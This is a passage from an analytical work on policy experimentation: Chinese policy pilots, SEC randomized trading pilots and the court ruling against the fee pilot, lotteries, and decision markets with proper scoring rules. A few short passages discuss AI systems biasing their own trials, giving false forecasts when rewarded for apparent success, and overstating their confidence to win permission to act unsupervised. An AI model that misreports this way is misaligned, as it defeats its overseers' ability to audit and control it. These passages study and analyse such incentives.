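The same delay affects new policies. In 2025 Congress let workers deduct part of their overtime pay, and for the first year employers didn't have to report the amounts separately. By mid-April 2026, 25 million people had claimed the deduction. Holtzblatt thinks eligibility alone can't explain so many claims, since the Tax Policy Center had estimated that 9 percent of taxpaying households would benefit. The deduction expires at the end of 2028, and she expects Congress to have no reliable data on compliance with it by then.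 The IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. At that pace, the first full estimate to include audits of 2025 returns would appear around 2031.

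## China's policy pilots: a central government that creates variation

A tax agency can test changes on individual returns, but a government has to test a new way of funding local services on whole counties or cities. China's central government has organized such trials since the 1980s, with some places running a new policy while the rest of the country keeps the old one. The pilots show that a powerful central government need not impose the same policy everywhere, and that trials produce less reliable evidence when the people running them want them to succeed.

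### From point to surface

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann called the Chinese system "experimentation under hierarchy". *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (Heilmann, 2008) describes how local officials supply ideas and practical knowledge, and the central government decides what becomes national policy.

A formal pilot starts when a ministry issues general guidelines, often for something a local government has already tried. The ministry names provinces as "experimentation points" or invites volunteers, and the provinces usually pick the cities or counties. Each site then publishes its own plan. If the results please the center, it may add sites in further waves, promote some of them as models and finally adopt the policy nationwide. Chinese officials call this moving "from point to surface". Carbon trading, for example, began in 2011 in five cities and two provinces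 and went national in 2021. When a pilot disappoints, the center usually stops expanding it rather than openly canceling it.

The practice dates from the 1940s, when the Communist Party was too weak to carry out land reform everywhere at once and adjusted it from region to region. Heilmann credits later pilots with much of China's economic transformation, but finds that they worked best where political elites could profit from new kinds of business. They largely failed to provide social goods, which would have required public oversight and strict central enforcement. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* argues that accounts like Heilmann's give the central government too much credit, because many reforms began with farmers, entrepreneurs and low-level officials.

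### Where the pilots took place

Wang and Yang's *Policy Experimentation in China* (2025) is the most thorough study of the pilots. According to their 2021 working paper of the same name, they collected nearly every government document from 1980 to 2020 that mentioned experimentation points or zones, 19,812 in all, and identified 633 pilots led by 98 central ministries and commissions. They then linked the pilots to local incomes, budgets and the careers of the officials involved. About 54 percent of the pilots became national policy. The data include failed pilots but leave out local trials that the central government never took up, so they cover only policies that already had some support in Beijing.

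China's main planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, says that pilot sites should be "fairly representative". Wang and Yang checked this by comparing each pilot's sites with places that did not take part. In 80.7 percent of pilots, the sites had a higher average GDP per person the year before the pilot, whereas random choice would produce this result in roughly half. The gap was statistically significant in 50.5 percent of pilots, compared with about 10 percent expected under random choice.

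Pilots that involved several ministries were slightly less skewed toward richer places than simpler pilots were, even though the need for better-trained staff in a complicated trial could be one good reason to start in those places. The skew was larger when the central government had not set a timetable for national adoption beforehand, which is when it had the most to learn.

Local leaders' career incentives help explain where pilots took place. Leaders who took part in a successful pilot were 22.3 percent more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one had no such advantage. Cities joined more pilots when their leaders had more to gain from promotion. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, that province got 28.8 percent more of the ministry's pilots. The central government also avoided places with recent unrest. Wang and Yang estimate that conflicting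 incentives within the government account for nearly half of the skew toward richer sites.

### Good sites and extra effort

Suppose a country has 100 counties, of which 20 are rich. A training program would raise incomes by 6 percent in each rich county and 1 percent in each poor one. Adopting it everywhere would raise incomes by an average of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 percent. The central government tries the program in ten counties and measures the gain in each correctly. If eight of the ten are rich, the average gain in the trial is 5 percent.

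Now suppose local officials give the program extra money and attention while the trial lasts, which adds 1.5 points in any county.

| Trial sites | Gain with ordinary effort | Gain with extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random (2 rich and 8 poor on average) | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 rich and 2 poor | 5.0% | 6.5% |

If the program must raise incomes by at least 3 percent to be worth its cost, the central government should reject it. Only a trial with randomly chosen sites and ordinary effort would lead to that decision.

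The center could correct for the choice of sites by weighting the results, as a tax agency does with an unrepresentative sample. If the sites had received only ordinary effort, weighting the rich sites at 20 percent and the poor sites at 80 percent would bring the estimate back to 2 percent, provided that the poor counties in the trial resemble those outside it. The effect of extra effort is harder to remove. With extra effort at every site, the weighted estimate would be 3.5 percent, and the trial would contain no information about the program under ordinary conditions. Choosing the sites at random or adding 50 more would not fix this.

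Counties in a pilot spent about 5 percent more on the budget area it covered, such as agriculture or infrastructure. Wang and Yang compared this with the same county's other spending and with the same kind of spending elsewhere, so a booming local economy or a national farm program can't explain the increase. When a policy went national, counties that had not been in the pilot did not raise their spending in the same way. Pilot spending rose more where local leaders had stronger prospects of promotion, which suggests that officials spent the extra money partly to get a good result. Some of it may also have covered the one-time cost of going first.

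### What the center failed to discount

A careful central government would allow for these advantages before adopting a policy. To test whether China's did, Wang and Yang looked for windfalls that could improve a site's results but had nothing to do with the policy. County governments earn money when farmland is converted to other uses, and changes in national interest rates affect that income more in counties with plenty of land suitable for building. When such a windfall doubled a pilot county's land revenue in a year, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally.

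Their second test looked at trials during which the local leader changed. When the new leader's promotion incentives were one standard deviation stronger than the old leader's, the policy's chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points. Lobbying could explain part of this increase, since an ambitious new leader might promote the policy in Beijing as well as work harder on it locally.

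These effects are moderate, given that about half of all pilots succeed anyway. They show that the center did not fully correct for irrelevant advantages, but they don't show how much it corrected. The published version of the study says only that the center is "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting the results, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

Among policies that went national, the effect on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller outside the trial than within it. Favorable sites and extra effort probably explain much of the drop, but some decline would be expected even after a perfectly fair trial, because the central government tends to adopt the policies with the best results, and some of those results are partly luck. Counties that resembled the pilot sites gained more from the national policies, so the choice of sites may also have tilted policy toward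 richer regions.

One long pilot let provinces deal directly with counties on budgets, bypassing the cities in between. The first counties to join were much richer than average, but later waves included more poor ones, and by 2013 more than 1,100 counties had joined. Wang and Yang found that the reform helped richer counties grow and hurt poorer ones, including poor counties that had joined early. They project that its average effect nationwide would have been about zero. After the first two years, the central government would have seen mostly counties that benefited. It ended the pilot in 2015 without adopting the reform nationwide.

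### Who should control a trial

A policy can look good without anyone falsifying data. In the training program example, the central government measures every county's gain correctly and can still adopt a program that isn't worth its cost.

An agency can also make a useless policy look successful by choosing which outcomes to report. Suppose it tests the policy on ten unrelated outcomes, with a 5 percent chance of a false success on each. The chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and the agency can report that outcome. Choosing the end date can have the same effect. If a useless policy is equally likely to look good or bad in any year, an agency that can run the trial for up to four years and stop after the first good one has a 15 in 16 chance of ending on a good year. Wang and Yang did not measure how often Chinese ministries choose outcomes or end dates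 in these ways.

Some pilots were meant as demonstrations rather than neutral tests. Nearly a third of the pilots had a timetable for national adoption before they started, and *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public* (2024) describes how pilots can help build support for controversial policies. Choosing capable sites and working hard at them makes sense for a demonstration, but it becomes a problem when someone later treats the results as an estimate of what the policy would do everywhere.

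A body outside the ministry could choose the pilot sites at random, drawing separately from rich and poor counties. It would need to choose enough sites for each pilot, because a single county isn't representative even when it is chosen at random. About a quarter of Chinese pilots had only one site. The same body could publish the outcomes to be measured, the comparison group and the end date before the trial begins. It could also keep a public register of every pilot, so that failed pilots stay on record.

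To correct separately for extra effort, the central government could limit each site to the budget it would have under a national program, and keep measuring results after officials no longer have a promotion to win. It could also introduce successful policies in the remaining counties in random order, and compare the counties that had started with those still waiting. This would show how the policy works once it is routine.

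These safeguards have drawbacks. A county chosen by lot may carry out the policy badly, although the center needs to know about such problems before it extends the policy to every similar county. The agency may have to defend the lottery in court. Removing the career rewards could also lead to fewer trials, since the ambition that distorts pilots is part of why officials run them.

### Less variation since 2013

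A central government that creates variation can also stop creating it. The number of new pilots peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that local governments had originated about 80 percent of new policies. But after 2013, centrally promoted policies made up a growing share of what local governments did, and those governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. Quick compliance also replaced innovation as the way for officials to improve their chances of promotion.

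Luo and colleagues estimate that top-down industrial policies fit local conditions 18 to 22 percent worse, as when wind farms were built in provinces with little wind. They put the lost output at ¥400 billion. To measure the effect of fit, they compared industries that suited a place with industries that didn't, much as researchers in Germany compared districts where the minimum wage affected pay more with districts where it affected pay less. But local control also had drawbacks. Officials were less likely to learn from cities led by their rivals, and adoption of a policy fell by about 40 percent after the official who created it left.

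Heffer and Schubert (2023), in *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, dispute the common view that Xi Jinping's centralization has paralyzed local experimentation. Tsai and Lin, in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, describe a process in which a central document permits local governments to design their own versions of a reform and report back. This process still produces variation, but only within the direction the center has chosen. *Explaining Policy Failure in China* finds that in aviation, where a single central agency had controlled the experiments, the system later struggled to produce policies that differed much from one another.

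### If an AI system ran its own trials

Wang and Yang's evidence is about officials with career incentives, which an AI system would not have. It could still favor easy sites if its developers rewarded it for successful trials. Even without such a reward, a system that tried to do as much good as possible during the trial would send the training program to rich counties first, because the program helps most there. Its results would then be biased in the same way as an ambitious official's.

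An AI system might also run policy trials better than the Chinese government. It could choose trial counties by lottery, exactly as the plan required, and adjust for differences in county wealth. It would have more trouble keeping effort equal across counties as long as people ran the local offices, because they would know a trial was under way. If the system ran those offices too, it could give every county the same attention or give the trial sites more. An outside auditor would need records of what the system did in each county, as well as the results, to tell which had happened.

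Requiring fair trials in the system's instructions would not be enough. China's planning commission asked in writing for representative sites, but most pilots still went to richer places. An outside body would be in a stronger position if it drew the trial sites by lot itself and set the end date before seeing any results.

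## US stock-market pilots: randomized rules and the law

Chinese officials mostly chose their own pilot sites, and they chose rich ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has run trials in which companies had no say over which of them got the new rule. Since 2005 it has twice tested a new trading rule on some stocks while similar stocks kept the old one. A court stopped a third large trial that the SEC had planned.

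### Short selling and every third stock

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. From 1938, the SEC's "uptick rule", roughly speaking, allowed short sales only at a price above the last sale price, so that short sellers couldn't keep pushing down a falling stock. By the 2000s, the SEC wanted to know whether the rule still did any good.

*Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes how SEC staff ranked the stocks in the Russell 3000, an index of large US companies, by trading volume and exempted every third one from the rule. That left 1,000 stocks without the rule and 2,000 with it. Neighbors in the ranking were much alike apart from the rule, although the exempt stocks weren't chosen by lottery. The pilot, part of a set of rules called Regulation SHO, began on May 2, 2005.

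*It's SHO Time!* (Diether, Lee and Werner, 2009) found that short selling increased in the exempted stocks but that their daily returns and volatility did not change. Trading costs rose slightly for exempted stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC relied largely on studies of the pilot when it abolished the rule for every stock in July 2007.

A financial crisis followed within about a year, and many people blamed short sellers for making it worse. In 2010 the SEC introduced a milder restriction, which applies to a stock only after its price has fallen by 10 percent in a day. The pilot had run in fairly calm markets, so it provided little evidence of what the uptick rule does in a panic. By the time of the crisis, the rule no longer applied to any stock. Keeping it on a few hundred stocks would have given researchers a comparison group.

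### A five-cent tick for small companies

The tick size is the smallest step between the prices traders can quote, and for most US stocks it is one cent. Some members of Congress thought a wider tick would make small companies' shares more profitable for dealers to trade, which would lead more small companies to go public. From October 2016 to September 2018, the SEC and the exchanges tested a five-cent tick on stocks of companies worth $3 billion or less.

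The pilot covered about 2,400 stocks, sorted by price, size and trading volume and assigned to groups at random within each category. About half kept prices in one-cent steps. The rest went into three groups of about 400. In the first, traders had to quote prices in five-cent steps but could still trade at prices in between. In the second, most trades also had to take place at five-cent steps. The third had the same rules as the second, plus limits on trading away from the exchanges.

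Suppose a stock's best buying and selling prices are two cents apart. Buying 100 shares and immediately selling them costs $2. With a five-cent tick, the gap is at least five cents, so the same trades cost at least $5. In return, more shares are usually available at the best price, which helps people with large orders. Researchers found both effects. In *The Price Effects of Liquidity Shocks*, Albuquerque, Song and Yao (2020) also found that the prices of stocks whose gap had been below five cents fell by 1.75 to 3.2 percent relative to the control group.

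The SEC let the pilot end and the penny tick returned. The pilot did not directly test whether a wider tick would lead more companies to go public, because it included only companies already listed. But if Congress had imposed the wider tick on every small company in 2016, analysts would have struggled to separate a price drop of 2 or 3 percent from everything else that moved small stocks in those years.

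### The fee pilot that never ran

The third trial was about exchange fees. On most exchanges, a trader who accepts a posted offer pays a fee, and the exchange passes most of it as a rebate to the trader who posted the offer. Since 2005 the SEC has capped the fee at $0.0030 a share. Brokers usually keep the rebates, so they may send an order to the exchange that pays them most instead of the one that is best for the customer. Defenders of the system say that rebates attract better offers and so benefit everyone.

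There was little good evidence either way. Nasdaq had cut its fees and rebates on 14 stocks for four months in 2015. In 2016, an SEC advisory committee voted 15 to 1 for a proper pilot, and the SEC adopted one in December 2018. The ruling that ended the pilot, *New York Stock Exchange LLC, et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (reproduced on FindLaw), describes the plan.

| Group | Stocks, chosen at random | Maximum fee per share | Rebates |
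|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fee | 730 | $0.0010 | Allowed |
| No rebates | 730 | $0.0030 | Banned |
| Control | All others | $0.0030 | Allowed |

The pilot would have lasted one year, or two if the SEC extended it, with six months of data collection before and after. It would have covered only the exchanges, although about a third of trading took place elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and Cboe sued in February 2019. On June 16, 2020, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit struck down the pilot.

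The SEC had acknowledged that it didn't know whether the fees were doing harm, and it took no side in the dispute. It wanted the pilot to deliver an "exogenous shock" to the market so that it could measure the response. A statistician would call that good design, because the change in fees would have been unrelated to how the stocks were already doing. In the judges' view, the agency was disrupting an industry without any plan to fix anything.

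The law governing the SEC lets it make rules that are "necessary or appropriate" for carrying out the law's purposes, and forbids it to burden competition unnecessarily. The court held that this power does not cover a rule that imposes large, costly and unequal requirements merely to find out whether there is a problem worth regulating. The SEC had also weakened its case by conceding that the pilot might make trading worse and raise investors' costs.

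### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling is limited in scope. The judges wrote that the SEC's right to run experiments was not the issue, and they contrasted this pilot with a trial of a rule that an agency is considering adopting. They did not hold that random assignment is unfair. They were also interpreting a securities law, so Congress could change the result by authorizing such trials, and an agency with a different statute might have more freedom. Still, this court hears many of the challenges to federal agencies, so the decision may make other agencies cautious about similar pilots.

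One judge agreed with the result but called it a closer case. The judge thought the SEC certainly may run pilots to help solve a problem it has identified, even at some cost to the market. One commenter had counted 17 SEC pilots then in progress. The judge faulted the SEC only for not naming the problem or explaining how the results would guide its next step. Markets Media's *Transaction Fee Pilot Hits a Wall* (2020) quotes a passage from the decision that would give the SEC even more room, suggesting that it could have relied on the harm done by uncertainty itself if it had argued that this harm was serious enough to justify the burden.

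The judges also disagreed about why the tick-size pilot had been lawful. In the main opinion, the court accepted the exchanges' argument that Congress had ordered it. The concurring judge pointed out that a bill calling for the pilot had passed only the House and the SEC had gone ahead on its own authority. If the concurring judge is right, agencies have more room to experiment than the main opinion implies.

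The court was reasonably concerned that an agency would have a great deal of power if it could impose costs on anyone for as long as it wanted to study a question. But the ruling also puts an agency that admits it doesn't know in a weaker position than one that claims to have found a problem. An agency that has publicly committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to accept trial results that contradict it.

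### The same fee cap for every stock

In September 2024 the SEC changed the rules without a pilot. It cut the maximum fee to $0.0010 a share for all stocks priced at $1 or more, the cap it had wanted to test on 730 of them. It also introduced a half-cent tick for stocks whose buying and selling prices are on average no more than 1.5 cents apart. Davis Polk's *Reg NMS resized* gives the SEC's estimate that the half-cent tick would cover almost 1,800 stocks and about 66 percent of the shares traded.

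The exchanges sued over the fee cap and lost in October 2025. In *Cboe Global Markets, Inc., et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Garcia (2025) wrote for the court that an agency may rely on basic economic theory and has no general duty to produce empirical evidence.

In theory, lower fees would leave the total cost of trading about the same. Suppose someone offers a share at $10.000. The buyer pays a fee of $0.003, for a total of $10.003. The exchange keeps $0.0002 of the fee and pays the seller the other $0.0028 as a rebate, so the seller gets $10.0028. If the fee is cut to $0.001 and the exchange still keeps $0.0002, the rebate falls to $0.0008. A seller who still wants $10.0028 has to ask for $10.002, and the buyer again pays $10.003. Neither gains or loses, and the posted price is closer to what the buyer pays. In practice, prices move only in steps of a cent or half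 a cent, so price changes could offset the smaller rebate only on average. The SEC also cited newer studies that supported the theory.

The two court decisions are legally consistent. In 2024 the SEC identified the problems it wanted to fix, and the smaller tick forced it to act, because a fee of 0.3 cents is more than half of a half-cent tick and would have distorted prices. But together the decisions mean that the SEC couldn't test a fee on 730 stocks to learn its effects, yet could later impose the same fee on all of them based on its predicted effects.

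If the 2024 rules take effect, they will produce better evidence about ticks than about fees. Researchers could use a regression discontinuity to compare stocks just above and below the 1.5-cent cutoff, as they did with hospitals near the profit limit. The fee cap has no such cutoff, so they would have to compare the market before and after the change.

Neither change is in force yet. The SEC suspended both during the lawsuit and then postponed them to November 2026. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026), issued on June 11, postponed them again, to November 2027, because firms said they had too many other new rules to prepare for. On the same day, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611, which stops an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. In *Statement Regarding Minimum Pricing Increments And Access Fee Caps*, the SEC's chairman,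 Atkins (2026), told staff to review the new fee cap and tick sizes by the end of the year.

Gayed (2026) reported in October 2026, in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, that a senior SEC official expected the SEC to drop Rule 611 in the first quarter of 2027, and that the SEC also planned to rewrite the fee cap and the tick size. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, also puts the next proposals in early 2027. More than six years after the court stopped the pilot, the old fee cap still applies and nobody has run the test. If the SEC changes all three rules for every stock at about the same time, researchers will have trouble separating their effects.

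### Objections to drawing lots

Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011), in *Randomizing Law*, argue that governments should test laws the way researchers test drugs, by assigning them at random. They think trials could also break political deadlocks, because two parties that disagree about what a law will do may still agree to try it. The parties could write the statute so that the better version takes effect automatically.

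A lottery deliberately treats similar people differently. Many companies wrote to the SEC asking it to leave their shares out of the fee pilot. The best reply is that a lottery gives everyone the same chance of each rule, while ordinary laws use categories that favor some people from the start. American courts mostly accept unequal economic rules if the government has a rational reason for them. In *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), a federal appeals court let New York test work requirements for welfare recipients in only some districts, reasoning that a state need not choose between doing nothing and acting everywhere. An equal chance is a weaker defense when the stakes are high, and few people would accept prison terms set by lottery even if every prisoner had the same odds.

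Unlike participants in a medical trial, companies and investors in a market pilot don't give their consent. But governments don't ask for individual consent to ordinary laws either, even untested ones that apply to everybody. Many people still dislike experiments. *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people, who often disapproved of a random comparison between two policies even when they would have accepted either one for everyone. This objection is hard to defend, since nobody in such an experiment gets anything people object to, but a government that depends on public trust can't ignore it. It can announce the trial, have the legislature approve it and let people leave when their health or freedom is at stake. If people leave, researchers could still use the random assignment as an instrument,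 as they did in Oregon, where most of the lottery winners never enrolled.

The charge that a trial knowingly gives some people the worse rule is harder to answer. Officials often strongly suspect which rule is worse at the outset, even if nobody knows, and the results may confirm their suspicion long before the trial is due to end. A stopping rule fixed in advance limits the harm.

Sometimes a government can avoid the problem because it can't reach everyone at once. In 1997 Mexico began Progresa, which paid poor mothers if their children attended school and the family visited a clinic. The government didn't have the money or staff to start everywhere, so some villages had to wait, and it used a lottery to decide which. Among the 506 villages chosen for the evaluation, it drew 320 to start in 1998, and the other 186 joined about a year and a half later. Schultz (2004), in *School Subsidies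 for the Poor*, found that enrollment rose by about 3.4 percentage points on average. The comparison ended when the last villages joined, so it could measure short-run effects much better than effects on the children's later lives.

The SEC could introduce its fee cap in the same way, for half of all stocks in November 2027 and for the rest a year later. This would stagger a rule the SEC had already justified, so it seems compatible with the 2020 ruling, although no court has considered the question. Brokers would have to handle two fee caps for a year, but the 2024 rules already require them to handle two tick sizes.

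### Splitting the population to limit the damage

In *Public Policy in an Uncertain World* (2013), the economist Charles Manski gives a reason for treating people differently other than collecting data. An investor who can't tell which of two companies will do better buys shares in both, and a government that can't tell which of two policies is better can likewise use both. Manski calls this approach adaptive diversification.

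Suppose the current job program gets 60 percent of its participants into work. A new program might get between 50 and 75 percent into work, and nobody can say how likely each figure is. For each choice, the government can calculate its regret, which is how far the result falls short of what it would have achieved had it known the new program's true rate.

| Share given the new program | Regret if the new program achieves 50% | Regret if it achieves 75% | Worst case |
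|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| 60% | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| Everyone | 10 points | 0 points | 10 points |

The worst case is smallest when the two regrets are equal. If a is the known result of the current program and the new one lies between L and H, the share that should get the new program is

(H − a) / (H − L),

which here is 15 ÷ 25, or 60 percent. If the government draws that 60 percent by lot, it also gets a randomized trial without having set out to run one. Suppose the first year's results narrow the range to between 58 and 66 percent. The share for the next group of participants becomes 6 ÷ 8, or 75 percent, and the worst case drops to 1.5 points.

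This protection can lower the average result. If 50 and 75 percent were equally likely, giving everyone the new program would average 62.5 percent, while splitting the participants would average 61.5. The share who should get the new program also depends on the range of results the government considers plausible. If the lowest plausible result were 40 percent instead of 50, only 43 percent of participants should get it.

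In this example, an AI system that maximized its expected results would give everyone the new program, leaving nobody for comparison. A system that guarded against its worst mistake would split the population between the two programs, producing the evidence even without instructions to help outside auditors. But it would stop splitting the population once the whole range lay above 60, and would then produce no new evidence about the old program. To detect later changes, it would need a permanent random sample like the one the tax agency keeps.

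Manski's argument might also help an agency in court. A regulator that divided stocks between two fee caps to limit the damage from a wrong choice would not be acting merely to gather data. This defense is untested, and the SEC would still have to show that it had reason to doubt the existing cap.

### Stocks that affect one another

The calculation in the table assumes that there are no spillovers between stocks, but there often are, because the same traders deal in thousands of them. A fund that wants to sell 300 stocks short may use one computer program for the whole list. If the uptick rule still covers two-thirds of the list, the fund may trade cautiously in all 300. Comparing exempted with restricted stocks would then understate the effect of removing the rule everywhere.

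Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2020), in *Potential Pilot Problems*, looked for this effect in July 2007, when the SEC abolished the rule for the stocks that still had it. The pilot stocks had already been exempt for two years, so their rules didn't change, yet short sellers became more aggressive in those stocks too. This fits the idea that short sellers trade from lists. But no stock kept the rule after that date, so the finding depends on comparing the periods before and after the change, and markets became turbulent within weeks.

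Spillovers can also exaggerate an effect, as they would if the job program only moved jobs between towns. A wider tick might draw dealers away from the control stocks, and that part of the gain would disappear once every stock had the wider tick. Researchers can limit spillovers between towns by varying the policy across whole regions, but traders move so easily between American stocks that it is hard to find a group of stocks isolated from the rest.

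### Hundreds of questions for one experiment

Good experiments are rare, so researchers reuse the same ones. More than 80 papers have used the short-selling pilot to study questions it was not designed to answer, such as whether it affected workplace safety or corporate investment. More than 60 papers have used the tick-size pilot.

Some of their findings will be flukes, just as a useless policy will look successful if an agency tests it on enough outcomes. Heath and colleagues used real company data to simulate a randomized trial in which the treatment affected only 10 of 293 outcomes. The usual tests flagged all 10, but they also flagged about 15 others by chance, so most of the apparent effects were false.

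They then collected 434 outcomes that researchers had studied with the short-selling pilot. If the pilot had affected none of them, about 22, or 5 percent, should have looked significant by chance. The papers reported 219 as significant, but only about a tenth remained significant once Heath and colleagues allowed for the number of tests. Some of the other effects may be real, since the corrections missed roughly one true effect in five in the simulations. But researchers' choices about which companies to include and which variables to control for probably also contributed to the large number of positive results. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2023) shows that such choices can produce a significant result even when the rule and the outcome are unrelated.

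Heath and colleagues recommend a higher statistical threshold for each new question studied with the same experiment. The usual test requires an estimate to be at least about 1.96 times its standard error. They suggest 2.5 times if the experiment has already produced 5 findings, and 3 times after 20. They also suggest starting with the outcomes the experiment was meant to change, so that the lowest threshold applies to those. When the outcomes are tested in that order, the evidence that short sellers made more trades meets the threshold, but the evidence that they held larger positions does not.

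A government that rarely varied its policies would make this problem worse, because researchers would all rely on the same few experiments, and software can now test thousands of outcomes in a day. More data on the same 1,000 stocks wouldn't solve it, because any chance difference between them and the other 2,000 would remain. A new experiment on a newly randomized set of stocks would test each old finding independently.

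## Decision markets: scoring forecasts for policies never tried

When the SEC lowered its fee cap for every stock in 2024, it relied on a prediction of what the lower cap would do. A government that can't or won't run trials might get better predictions by paying advisers for accuracy. This works well for forecasts of rainfall and elections, where everyone eventually sees what happened, but much less well for choosing between policies, because the government sees only the results of the policy it adopts.

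### How an adviser can profit from a false forecast

Suppose a city is about to adopt one of two job programs, A or B. It asks an adviser how likely each is to meet its target, and adopts the one with the higher forecast. A year later it pays the adviser

$1,000 × (1 − (y − p)²),

where p is the adviser's forecast for the adopted program, and y is 1 if the program met its target and 0 if it did not. With only one program to forecast, this would be a sensible contract. If the true chance of success is q, the squared error averages q(1 − q) + (p − q)². That is smallest when p equals q, so the adviser earns most by being honest. Economists call a payment with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

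With two programs, the adviser can score better by lying. Suppose the adviser believes that program A has a 10 percent chance of success and program B has a 60 percent chance.

| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | City adopts | Adviser's expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | 60% | B | $760 |
| Understating B | 10% | 5% | A | $910 |

A will almost certainly fail, so its result is easy to predict. By understating B's chances, the adviser gets the city to adopt A and then earns a high score for forecasting A's failure. Nobody tries B, so nobody discovers that the forecast of 5 percent was false. The city scores only the forecast for A, which was honest, so the adviser's record looks excellent.

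Betting markets have the same weakness. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the outcome under each option. An organization then picks the option with the best forecast and cancels all bets on the others. In one version, each trader earns money by improving on the previous trader's forecast.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecasts a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind, but one trader believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company picks wind, and the correction earns nothing. The trader does better to correct the solar forecast and also claim that wind has no chance of a profit. The company then invests in solar, and the trader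 is paid for correctly forecasting that solar was a poor investment.

### Every policy needs some chance of adoption

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm formalized the problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They proved that if the decision-maker follows a deterministic rule, such as always choosing the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honest forecasts about every option pay an adviser more than any other forecasts would. A flat fee of $5 would remove any reason to lie, but the adviser would earn the same for a careless forecast as for an accurate one.

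Chen and colleagues showed that a decision market can provide strict rewards if and only if its decision rule has full support, meaning that every option keeps some chance of adoption whatever the forecasts are. They note technical exceptions for a single adviser but think these are unlikely to be useful in practice.

Full support, which is a version of overlap, is necessary to strictly reward honest forecasts. If the city will certainly not adopt B, traders' pay depends only on how A turns out. Two traders who agree about A but disagree about B would then maximize their expected pay with the same forecast. That forecast can't match both traders' beliefs about B, so the payment can't strictly reward both of them for honesty.

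It is also enough for every program to have some chance of being adopted (full support), if the city divides each score by the chance it had of adopting that program. Suppose the city adopts the program with the higher forecast 99 percent of the time and the other one 1 percent. When it adopts the less likely program, it multiplies the score by 100. The IRS could weight its audits in the same way.

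| | From the program with a 99% chance | From the program with a 1% chance | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (B is the favorite) | 0.99 × $760 ÷ 0.99 = $760 | 0.01 × $910 × 100 = $910 | $1,670.00 |
| B understated at 5% (A is the favorite) | 0.99 × $910 ÷ 0.99 = $910 | 0.01 × $457.50 × 100 = $457.50 | $1,367.50 |

The chances cancel out, so the adviser expects the full score for both forecasts whichever program is the favorite. The adviser therefore no longer gains anything by steering the city toward A, and the false forecast for B now costs the adviser $302.50 on average. Chen and colleagues compare the city to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded.

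### What the weight of 100 costs

The expected pay is right, but actual payments vary widely. An honest adviser usually gets about $770, but one time in 100 gets about $91,000. The standard deviation is roughly $9,300, more than five times the average. The city could instead pay a fixed fee and subtract the weighted errors, which would cut the standard deviation to about $2,600. But one time in 1,000, the city would try A, A would succeed, and the adviser would owe $81,000 minus the fee.

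Reducing the less promising program's chance of adoption makes this worse. At 0.1 percent, the weight would be 1,000. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) shows that the organizer's worst possible loss grows without limit as any option's chance of adoption approaches zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that would pass the risk to a third party. Repetition would also help, because the standard deviation of the average payment would fall to about $93 over 10,000 similar and independent decisions. An AI system could spread the risk this way if it chose job programs town by town, but not if it chose a country's currency.

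The lottery does the city relatively little harm. Adopting A instead of B lowers the chance of success by 50 points, so doing it 1 percent of the time lowers the average by half a point. Sticking to the result is harder. If advisers expect the mayor to cancel an unlucky draw, the policy that looks worse again has effectively no chance of being adopted, and the advisers lose their incentive to be honest. The mayor would be under pressure to cancel, for much the same reasons that companies objected to the SEC's pilots.

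The theorem also assumes that advisers care only about their scores. If the adviser's brother-in-law ran program A and would pay the adviser $1,000 for its adoption, the adviser would profit from the false forecast. It would raise A's chance of adoption from 1 to 99 percent, which is worth $980 to the adviser on average, and would cost only $302.50. An AI system that chose policies and also forecast the alternatives could have a similar reason to forecast falsely if its developers rewarded it for policies that appeared to succeed. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that are allowed to act without approval when they report high confidence. Even if their operators score every report for accuracy, the agents can gain from overstating their confidence because it gets them permission to act.

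### Good choices without honest comparisons

If the city only wants to choose the better program, it can avoid the lottery. It asks one adviser to recommend a program and forecast the chance p that it will work. If the program works, the city pays the adviser $1,000 × (2p − p²). If it fails, the city charges the adviser $1,000 × p². An adviser who reports a program's true chance q expects to earn $1,000 × q², which is $360 for B and only $10 for A. The adviser will therefore recommend B and report its true chance of 60 percent.

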